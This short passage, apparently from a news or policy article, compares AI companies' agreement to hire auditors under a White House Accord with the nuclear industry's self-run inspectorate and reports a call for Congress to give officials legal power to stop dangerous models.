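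The nuclear power industry also set up its own inspectorate, much as AI companies have now agreed to hire auditors. Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, argues that the inspectorate worked partly because a government regulator backed it. The White House Accord provides for auditors but no such regulator. Trahan wants Congress to act "before the next major incident", according to Capitol Releases. If it does, officials will have clear legal power to stop a dangerous model when that incident comes, even if the damage is small.
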